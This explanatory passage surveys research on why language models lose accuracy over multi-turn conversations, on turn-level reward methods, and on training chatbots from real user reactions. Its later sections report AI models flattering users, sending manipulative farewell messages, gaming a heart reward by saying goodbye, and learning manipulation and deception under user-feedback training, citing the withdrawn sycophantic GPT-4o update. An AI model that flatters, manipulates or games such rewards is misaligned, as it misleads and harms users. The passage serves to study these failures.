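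Language models choose each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the task came in a single message. When the task was spread over several turns, lowering it for both the assistant and the simulated user only cut unreliability from 41.0 to 29.7. Outputs can still vary at temperature 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them added about one point to its score.

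### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the transcripts for habits that went with failure and found four.

Models answer too early. In the coding and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Only the best attempt counts, so an early attempt can't lower the score directly. The researchers therefore suspect that early answers contain guesses that the model later treats as requirements. However, the comparison doesn't hold the problem fixed, and models may answer early more often on some kinds of problem than on others.

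Models also build on their old answers instead of starting again. Correct Python programs were 27% longer when the requirements had arrived over several turns, which suggests that the models kept code written for guesses they had abandoned.

A third habit is neglecting the middle of the conversation. The evidence is in the summaries, which had to cite their documents. In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from turns two and three.

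The last suspected cause is long replies. The evidence for it is somewhat stronger because Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction. The runs with the longest replies scored an average of 35.6, and those with the shortest scored 40.7, except on tasks that involved calls to other software, where the shortest replies did worst. Long replies may also explain why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for unsupported assumptions.

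The evidence on all four habits is correlational and comes from finished conversations. The study also compared released models without changing their training, so it can't show that single-turn RLHF caused the habits. Example answers or pretraining text could also be responsible, as they could for the shortage of clarifying questions.

### Would real users lose as much?

The simulated user is the study's other main limitation. Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem, because real people misunderstand terms, change their minds and give up. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user is also passive and seldom objects when the assistant makes a wrong assumption, which could make the results too pessimistic. A real customer who asked for a 20-minute playlist and got an hour of music would probably complain.

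The paper attributes the drop in performance to a mismatch between what users express and what models infer, and reports that rewriting the user's input before the model sees it recovers much of the loss. Like the single-message control, this result suggests that models can do the task once the request is clear. It doesn't show how often real users would have cleared up the misunderstanding themselves.

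The tasks also limit the conclusions, because all of them are in English and have answers that a program or a judge can score. An early attempt could be useful in a task like writing a short story, where the person may not know what they want until they see a draft. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when 31 complex instructions were each split into just two pieces, so the drop in these models doesn't depend on dividing an instruction into many messages, which may seem artificial.

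### Models of 2026, and users who change their minds

The models in the original study date from early 2025 or before. Laban later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The article gives no scores for individual models, so it is unclear which ones account for the modest overall improvement.

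Other tests of newer models also show losses, although they measure different things. In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than on its own single-turn baseline. The open Olmo 3 models lagged behind, which the paper attributes to training recipes that put little emphasis on multi-turn conversation. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tested agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-up requests. The paper warns that this gap isn't a clean measure of how much conversation lowers performance, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

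*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft study, is the most detailed test of recent models. Its simulated users add details, correct earlier ones, and build on finished tasks. They might ask for a restaurant in New York and then say they want Brooklyn, or find a restaurant and then ask the assistant to book it. To score these conversations automatically, Tack and colleagues used a problem with a known answer as the user's final request, then invented earlier details for the user to correct and earlier tasks for the user to finish. The program that checked answers to the original problem could then check the assistant's last answer.

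The table gives GPT-5.5's scores. Each kind of change happened twice, so the last row covers six changes in seven turns.

| What the user did | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Corrected details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
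| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Adding details lowered GPT-5.5's mathematics score by only 3 points, while the models in the earlier study lost 27 points on problems from the same source. Newer models may have become better at this, but the tests also differ. In the newer study, the user added details only twice, in scripted messages, whereas the earlier study split instructions into as many pieces as possible. Adding details still lowered the search score by 19 points, so the problem hasn't disappeared. The newer study used 200 mathematics problems, 100 each for databases and search, and 50 for software, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

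Switching tasks was the hardest change in mathematics and database work. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details and 82% after two switches. Misunderstanding the request explains only part of the difficulty. On database queries, restating the user's exact current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single message.

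Some of the study's most dramatic results are hard to interpret. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair with all three kinds of change. GPT-5.1 often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200, and its score didn't drop. The zeros may therefore reflect the tool-call limit as much as confusion about what the user wanted.

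*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also compares requests that change during a conversation with matched single-turn versions in four domains. It finds that performance drops after users clarify, reject or revise something, and reports that these drops can persist or deepen as the dialogue continues.

### Teaching a model from its own single-turn answers

If a model can solve a problem given in one message, its answer can be used to train for the same problem spread over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) presents a training method based on this idea.

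Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on math problems split across several turns. In the example replies, the model holds off on answering or asks for a missing detail until the last piece arrives, then gives a correct answer that the same model produced when it saw all the pieces together. This teaches the model to wait, but it then tends to wait too often.

The next stage runs two copies of the model. The student goes through the divided conversation and writes its own intermediate replies. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees all the pieces in one message and writes an answer $y$. The student then reads the teacher's answer token by token at the end of its own conversation, and training brings its predictions for each next token closer to the teacher's. The loss is

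$$L = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match. Unlike a single final reward, this loss gives a correction at every token of the answer. No stronger model is involved at this stage.

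The scores for mathematics were:

| Model | All pieces in one message, before training | Several turns, before | Several turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

Training closed 75% to 100% of the gap between scores on tasks spread over several turns and scores on the same tasks given in one message. It also lowered the smallest model's single-message score from 60.2 to 52.6, while the other models lost less than 5 points or improved slightly. After a little further training on database queries, Phi-4's multi-turn score rose from 38.5 to 82.2, close to its single-message score of 85.0.

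Both stages improved Llama 3.1 8B's score. Fine-tuning alone raised it from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the teacher raised it further, to 60.0 when the intermediate replies came from a fixed collection and to 71.7 when the student wrote them. As with REFUEL, training worked better on histories the model had produced itself.

The benchmark penalizes waiting unusually little because its user always has the missing detail and supplies it. A model that keeps holding back would poorly serve someone who has nothing to add or wants a rough answer now. Chen and colleagues also note that their simulated user never corrects earlier information or changes goals, which were the changes in the Microsoft study. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* extends self-teaching to these changes by giving the teacher only the requirements that still apply, and reports a significant improvement.

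### Reinforcement learning and shorter histories

Reinforcement learning can also train models on instructions divided across turns. Chen and colleagues cite two projects that do this with GRPO. One rewards correct answers and justified abstentions on a curriculum of increasing difficulty, and the other uses the model's single-turn behaviour as an anchor. Chen and colleagues object that such training must generate whole conversations at every step and then learn from a sparse reward at the end. Their own method also generates conversations, so its main advantage is the denser signal.

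A developer can also shorten the chat history without changing the model. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second component to condense the history in the background, keeping what still matters. This removed up to 72% of the tokens from ten-turn dialogues and narrowed the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance across 13 models. A summary can drop the assistant's abandoned guesses and other clutter, but if it drops a requirement by mistake, the model can't recover it from the condensed history.

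Small models nearly matched their single-message scores after training on their own answers, so most of the gap on these tasks comes from how they use the conversation rather than from a lack of mathematical skill. Condensing the history also helps, even without training, which fits the finding that old replies hurt performance.

Neither result shows why the models developed these habits. Chen and colleagues suggest that standard training reinforces early answers by rewarding the immediate reply. This is plausible, but all five models they tested had already been through instruction training, and they didn't compare versions with and without single-turn RLHF. The success of their method doesn't confirm the explanation either, because a method can fix a problem without reversing its original cause. The method also closed most of the gap without any conversation-level reward, so poor performance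 over several turns doesn't by itself prove that a model needs multi-turn RLHF.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Most conversations in the 2025 study fit within 8,000 tokens, but real ones can run much longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. This matters because it concerns a product used by real rather than simulated users. But failing to follow a safety rule is a different problem from failing to combine the details of a task, and the two may have different causes.

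One plausible cause is a shortage of good examples late in the training conversations, as in Anthropic's 2022 data on harmful requests. Another is that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones, as they seem to in the divided tasks. People who talk to an assistant for hours may also raise harder subjects than people who ask one question. Developers could separate the effects of length and subject by placing the same risky message after short and long histories and comparing the replies. They would also need to vary the earlier replies to tell whether the model is reacting to the length of the conversation or to what it has already written.

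## Crediting single turns for the outcome of a conversation, 2025–2026

In its simplest form, GRPO on whole conversations compares several that start from the same request and gives every turn in conversation $i$ the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a user wants a packing list for the country of Georgia, and the assistant has four conversations with a simulation of that user. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

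| Conversation | First turn | What happens next | Score | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks which Georgia | User answers, assistant writes the right list | 1 | +1 |
| B | Writes a list for the American state | User corrects it, assistant writes the right list | 1 | +1 |
| C | Asks which Georgia | Assistant misreads the answer | 0 | −1 |
| D | Writes a list for the American state | User leaves | 0 | −1 |

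The wrong list in B gets +1 because the user rescued the conversation, and the sensible question in C gets −1. The credit for asking and the credit for guessing each cancel out over the whole group.

More conversations would correct this. If the assistant asks half the time and gives the wrong list the other half, and asking leads to success 95% of the time while the wrong list does so 40% of the time, the average advantage in large groups is about +0.59 for asking and −0.59 for the wrong list. Crediting single turns is therefore mainly a way to learn from fewer conversations.

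*SocialRL* (2026) identifies another source of noise. GRPO compares every turn with the group's average outcome, although by the fifth turn one conversation may be nearly won and another nearly lost. PPO's critic can estimate a separate value for each conversation. GRPO also provides no learning signal when every conversation in a group scores the same, which is a risk with small groups, such as the groups of four in *When to Ask, When to Answer*.

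### The same problem with tools

Agents that search or run software also face this problem. *PBSD* (2026) writes out GRPO's gradient for search agents and shows that useful and useless searches in the same attempt receive the same advantage.

Ordinary GRPO can give unbalanced credit when attempts differ in length. If two successful attempts take two turns each and two failures take eight each, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it gives four turns +1 and sixteen turns −1. The version in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) copies each attempt's reward to all its turns before calculating the mean and standard deviation. The mean is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each turn in a successful attempt gets +2, each turn in a failed one gets −0.5, and the credits sum to zero.

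A program can often check a tool call immediately, for example by testing whether it used the right function, but it can't check a question to a user this way. Methods for conversations therefore need another source of turn-level signal, such as CollabLLM's compute-intensive look-ahead.

### A critic with hidden information

SWEET-RL, a method from 2025, trains a critic as ArCHer does, but also shows it information that the assistant can't see, such as a reference solution. If $c$ is that information, the advantage of a reply is

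$$A(s_h, y_h, c) = Q(s_h, y_h, c) - V(s_h, c)$$

Suppose a programmer wants a function that averages a column of numbers, and the reference solution skips blank cells. A critic given this solution can credit the assistant's question about blank cells before the programmer answers it. The assistant needs the critic only during training, so it can still work with people whose goals nobody has written down.

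On ColBench, a set of programming and web-design tasks with a simulated collaborator, SWEET-RL raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. Llama 3.1 8B trained with SWEET-RL matched or exceeded GPT-4o's performance.

Hidden information can also lead a critic to score a lucky guess as a good decision. A critic that is given which Georgia the user means will score a list for that Georgia above a clarifying question. Averaging the scores over users who mean different places avoids this bias, as it does for CollabLLM's rewards.

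### Turn rewards learned from outcomes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, get turn rewards from a model that learns only from final scores. The model, $\pi_\phi$, starts as a copy of the policy, and its reward for turn $k$ is a log-ratio like the one in DPO:

$$r_k = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid \text{history})}$$

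The sum runs over the tokens in the assistant's reply. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(\sum_k r_k)$ predicts the conversation's score. If clarifying questions appear mostly in successful conversations and wrong lists mostly in failed ones, the model can predict outcomes by making the questions more likely and the lists less likely. It then gives the questions higher rewards, although nobody labelled them.

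The scale of these rewards drifts during training, so a second version uses them only to divide the final score $R$ between the turns:

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\eta}}\,R$$

A small $\eta$ gives nearly all the credit to one turn, and a large one divides it evenly. Suppose the first turn gets 80% of the credit in conversation A and 30% in B, where the assistant recovered only after the correction. The first-turn rewards for A through D are then 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0, and GRPO normalizes them to advantages of about 1.6, 0.1, −0.8 and −0.8. The wrong list in B now has an advantage near zero, but the good question in C still gets the same penalty as the wrong list in D, because a conversation that scores zero has no reward to divide.

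Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on three tasks with a simulated user. The table shows the results with GRPO, measured by accuracy in mathematics tutoring, similarity to a target document in writing, and a language model's score for medical advice.

| How turns get credit | Tutoring | Writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same final score for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Final score divided at random | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
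| Final score divided by a language model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Learned turn rewards | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Final score divided by learned turn rewards | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Splitting the score among turns according to learned rewards beat the shared score on all three tasks, while splitting it at random did not, so the improvement depends on which turns get the credit. The paper's largest headline gain, 34.4% in tutoring with RLOO, is in a score that deducts points for long replies, so it overstates the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy rose only from 29.1 to 32.5, while the number of tokens fell by more than half.

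Wang and colleagues also had three experts pick the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The learned rewards used to divide the score matched 48 of the 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which did not have this training, matched 58.

### The user's next reply

In conversation B, the correction is evidence that the first turn went wrong. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses such reactions to assign credit or blame to everything the assistant did since the user's previous message, including tool calls.

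The reaction $f$ is +1 if the user confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies a requested detail. It is −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. The method normalizes these values across conversations at the same turn and adds them to the usual advantage:

$$A_{i,h} = A_i + \lambda\,\frac{f_{i,h} - \text{mean}(f_h)}{\text{std}(f_h)}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

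If the user in the Georgia example reacts well to both questions and badly to both wrong lists, the first-turn advantages become 1.5 in A, 0.5 in B, −0.5 in C and −1.5 in D. The wrong list in B still gets positive credit, but the credit for asking no longer cancels out across the group.

The baseline was GRPO with the same simulated users and only a final reward. Both methods were trained on airline and retail customer service and tested on nine domains from three versions of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that use tools. Averaged over three training runs, the reactions raised the success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for Qwen3 8B and from 42.5% to 52.7% for Qwen3 14B.

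The two Telecom domains account for 64% of the total gain at 8B and 97% at 14B. The other seven domains gain an average of about 2.7 points at 8B and 0.4 at 14B. In Telecom, the customer has to change settings on their own phone, so their next message often shows whether an instruction worked. In airline service, much of the work happens in a database that the customer can't see.

The 14B model may also have learned a specific skill, which is recovering from its own errors. On one Telecom test, it solved 73 tasks that the baseline failed, and in 68 of those the baseline had reached the error limit. In one example, the baseline kept trying to operate the customer's phone itself. The model trained on reactions made the same mistake, but recovered by asking the customer to do it.

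Zhao and colleagues also altered the reaction credit in single training runs at 8B:

| Reaction credit | All nine domains | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| On the preceding turn | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| None | 34.7% | 30.3% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| Randomized | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Reversed | 15.1% | 17.1% |

Randomizing the reactions removed the gain, so the gain came from the information in the reactions and not just from giving turns different credit. Reactions may also help because they can distinguish between turns even when every conversation in a group has the same outcome, which happened in 39% of groups with the 8B model and 31% with the 14B model.

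The simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, privately labels each message with the strategy behind it, and the program converts that label into $f$ without interpreting the user's words. Real users don't provide these labels, and some of their negative reactions, such as a change of mind, may have nothing to do with the assistant.

### Adding turn rewards to a final score

When a developer combines turn rewards with a final reward, their relative sizes matter. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained a sales agent with a final reward for selling and complying with rules. It also earned turn rewards for avoiding repetition and stock phrases and for keeping replies near 30 tokens. Their method, DuCA, normalizes the two kinds of advantage separately before adding them:

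$$A_h = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A_h^{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A_h^{\text{session}} - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}$$

Suppose a sale changes the advantage by 10 points in either direction and the quality of a reply changes it by 1. With both weights set to 1, the order of the steps makes a large difference:

| Turn | Sale | Reply | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
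|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reply, sale | 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Repetitive reply, sale | 10 | −1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fluent reply, no sale | −10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Repetitive reply, no sale | −10 | −1 | −1.09 | −2 |

If the program adds the rewards before normalizing, the quality of the reply hardly matters, but if it normalizes each reward first, quality counts as much as the sale. Multiplying the turn reward by 10 before adding would give the same proportions, so separate normalization amounts to automatically choosing a weight, which changes with the spread of the rewards.

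*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalizing them can also erase differences between them. Suppose two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, and the first response gets 0 on both. GRPO gives the second response an advantage of 0.71 whether it gets 1 on one reward or on both. Normalizing each reward before adding gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. The experiments cover tool calling, mathematics and code, but not conversations with users.

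With simulated customers, DuCA reached a conversion rate of 24.4%, compared with 22.9% for GRPO and 22.5% for GDPO. A language model judged whether the customer intended to buy. DuCA also cut repetition between turns from 15.3% under GRPO to 2.7%.

Separate normalization doesn't explain most of this. When Yang and colleagues removed it from DuCA, conversion was still 24.1% and repetition fell further, to 1.7%, although the compliance score dropped from 66.7 to 64.1. GDPO also normalizes rewards separately, and it produced fewer sales than GRPO. Unlike both, DuCA uses a critic that estimates values separately for the turn and session rewards. Training on single turns lowered conversion to 21.6% and raised repetition to 41.8%, a much larger effect than changing the order of normalization.

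### Comparing reward schemes in UserRL

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared several reward schemes in the same setting. They built eight environments with simulated users, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing games, and trained Qwen3 models on five of them. Each environment gives a reward $r_h$ whenever a turn makes measurable progress. GRPO then needs a reward for each turn, $\tilde r_h$, and a score for the whole conversation, which sets the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

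$$A_h = \frac{\tilde r_h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Using the raw turn rewards made training collapse. In a guessing game, a question earns 0 and a correct guess earns 1. If half the conversations succeed, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so every question gets an advantage of −1, even one that made the correct guess possible.

The researchers therefore tried three alternatives. The first gives every turn in a conversation the same reward, as ordinary GRPO does. The second gives each turn the discounted sum of its own and later rewards, $\sum_{j \ge h} \gamma^{j-h} r_j$. The third maps each reward to a value between 0.5 and 1, so that a turn without progress still gets some reward. For the whole conversation, they compared the plain sum of rewards with a discounted sum, $\sum_j \gamma^{j-1} r_j$, which favours early progress. The table gives average test scores.

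| Turn reward | Conversation score | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Discounted later rewards | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Mapped to 0.5–1 | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for every turn | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Discounting the conversation score raised the average by about 0.06 at both sizes, while giving turns different rewards lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04. Travel planning supplied 471 of the 1,010 test tasks, so it strongly influences these averages. Qian and colleagues conclude that scoring the whole conversation well matters more than dividing credit between turns with simple rules. This doesn't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who learned turn rewards from outcomes instead of using fixed rules, which can't separate useful questions from useless ones.

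### When a turn reward changes the goal

Some turn signals only help the model learn faster. An accurate critic is one example, because it estimates how each turn affects the final reward without changing that reward. Another is potential-based shaping, which CURIO uses. If $\Phi$ is an estimate of how well the conversation is going, the added reward is

$$F_h = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h)$$

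If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every conversation, a question that raises the estimate from 0.67 to 0.95 immediately receives an extra reward of 0.28. The remaining 0.95 is subtracted when the conversation ends, so the extra rewards total −0.67. Every other conversation with the same opening gets the same total, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

This works only if training credits each turn with all the rewards that follow. Dividing the final score between turns also leaves the conversation's total unchanged, but in Wang and colleagues' GRPO version, each turn's advantage depends only on its own share. The method therefore relies on the learned shares reflecting what each turn contributed.

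Other turn-level rewards change the goal of training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trains a simulated caregiver with one reward for turns that reduce the patient's resistance and distress, and a separate reward for the task. If the first reward has too much weight, the caregiver might avoid a necessary but upsetting request.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their reaction credit isn't policy-invariant. Suppose an honest reply leads to success 90% of the time but always provokes a challenge, while an agreeable reply leads to success 60% of the time and always pleases the user. If the assistant gives each reply half the time, the outcome contributes about +0.35 to the honest reply's advantage. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the reaction subtracts 0.5, so training makes the honest reply less likely. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the honest reply's advantage stays positive. Over one training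 run, favourable reactions rose from 70% to 83%, which could mean better service, more agreeable replies or both.

Discounting in UserRL also changes the goal by making later success worth less, which may be what users want. With $\gamma = 0.9$, asking a question that raises the chance of success from 85% to 94% but delays the answer by one turn lowers the expected discounted reward, since $0.9 \times 0.94$ is slightly less than 0.85.

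One way to limit the damage from an extra reward is to give it only when the main task succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to get than another, this worked better than adjusting the rewards' weights. A sales agent would then get no extra reward for short, fluent replies in a conversation that broke the rules. But the condition also removes credit from good turns, such as the question in C, when the conversation fails.

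## Real users' reactions as the reward, 2023–2026

Most of the rewards described so far came from programs, simulated users or paid raters. A company with a deployed chatbot can also collect real users' reactions, at almost no cost. These include whether users keep talking, whether they come back the next day, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, rephrased requests and complaints. Jaques and colleagues had trained small chatbots on such reactions in 2019. From 2023, companies tried the same with large language models, sometimes testing the results on their own users.

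### What each signal misses

Rewarding a model for keeping a conversation going can favour worse answers. Someone who asks for a packing list for Georgia and gets the right one will probably leave, but if the model confuses the country with the US state, the user sends a correction and the conversation gets longer. People may also stay for reasons other than enjoyment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines farewell messages such as "I exist solely for you" and tests whether curiosity, guilt or anger explains any extra engagement.

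Whether a user returns weeks later reflects the whole experience, but it doesn't show which of many replies brought them back, and people may also return out of dependence. Thumbs and star ratings apply to a single reply, but few people give them, and users may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them or has a pleasant tone.

Users' follow-up messages can contain feedback on a model's replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with feedback or an added detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A retry doesn't always mean the reply was bad, since the user may have left something out of the earlier request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that one message may call for several changes, each suited to different tasks,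 or give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

### A companion app and a heart button

Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models to predict how Chai users would react to a reply. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, drafted four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest, without using the scores to train the chatbot.

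The simplest version of the reward counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it. Another counted every reply as good unless the user pressed a button to regenerate it, and a third required that the user answer the reply and not regenerate it. Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to a chatbot using one of these versions or to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

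| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is suggestive but not conclusive. The paper's abstract links a 70% increase in length to a 30% increase in retention, but the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Length also depends on factors other than the replies, since conversations became 3% shorter when Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay.

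Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

Meta's assistant lets users put a heart on a reply, which they do for only about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since people who already like the product may both give more hearts and keep using it.

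Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the heart rate rose by 9.7% with a heart weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The larger increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

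The model also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart when they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes wrote goodbye turn after turn. Both versions ended replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. Those questions included routine offers of more help, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model asked fewer clarifying questions, though these are also unlikely to get a heart.

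Users also rarely put hearts on refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Removing such examples from its training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

Chai's continuation label counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure, while Meta's reward is higher for replies that sound like the end of a conversation. Neither signal shows whether a conversation ended because the user had what they needed or ended too soon.

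### Learning from what users write next

Jin and colleagues tried to learn from what users wrote in follow-up messages. When a user asked for changes, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the earlier reply using that feedback. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite, given only the conversation before the reply and a summary of the user's past preferences. For requests without feedback, a second method sampled 64 replies and used a reward model to choose the best and worst for that user.

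OpenAI's o3 compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. Training on rewrites made without the users' feedback reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on that feedback. Ten people also judged 50 turns each. They preferred models trained with the two methods to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

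Without filters that removed poor rewrites and low-quality examples, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, so a reward model still largely determined which feedback was used. Jin and colleagues also replaced the ChatGPT replies that users had reacted to with ones Llama generated to fit the surrounding conversation, so the link between feedback and reply was indirect. They trained on stored conversations and didn't test a model that keeps learning from its own users.

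The rewrite also contains information the model lacked when it first replied. If a user asks about Georgia, gets a list for the American state and answers "I meant the country", the preferred reply becomes a list for the country. A user who meant the state but got a list for the country produces the opposite pair. Neither pair favours a clarifying question, so this training can teach the model which meaning is more common, or which one suits a particular user, but not to ask which one the user means.

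*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model to respond as it would if it had already read the user's follow-up, without using rewritten pairs. The same limitation probably applies, because the training target still reflects what the user wrote later.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

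The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal is often useful, but user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The account doesn't compare versions with and without the thumbs reward, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from that data.

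The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage patterns, all of which could favour a flattering model. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later promised to add such a test and to let behavioural problems block a release.

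An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Manipulating a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama 3 8B talk with these users and collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model with KTO, which learns from replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare, and repeated the process with the updated model. In conversations of one or two turns, the model gave therapy-like support, booked travel, advised on risky choices and discussed politics.

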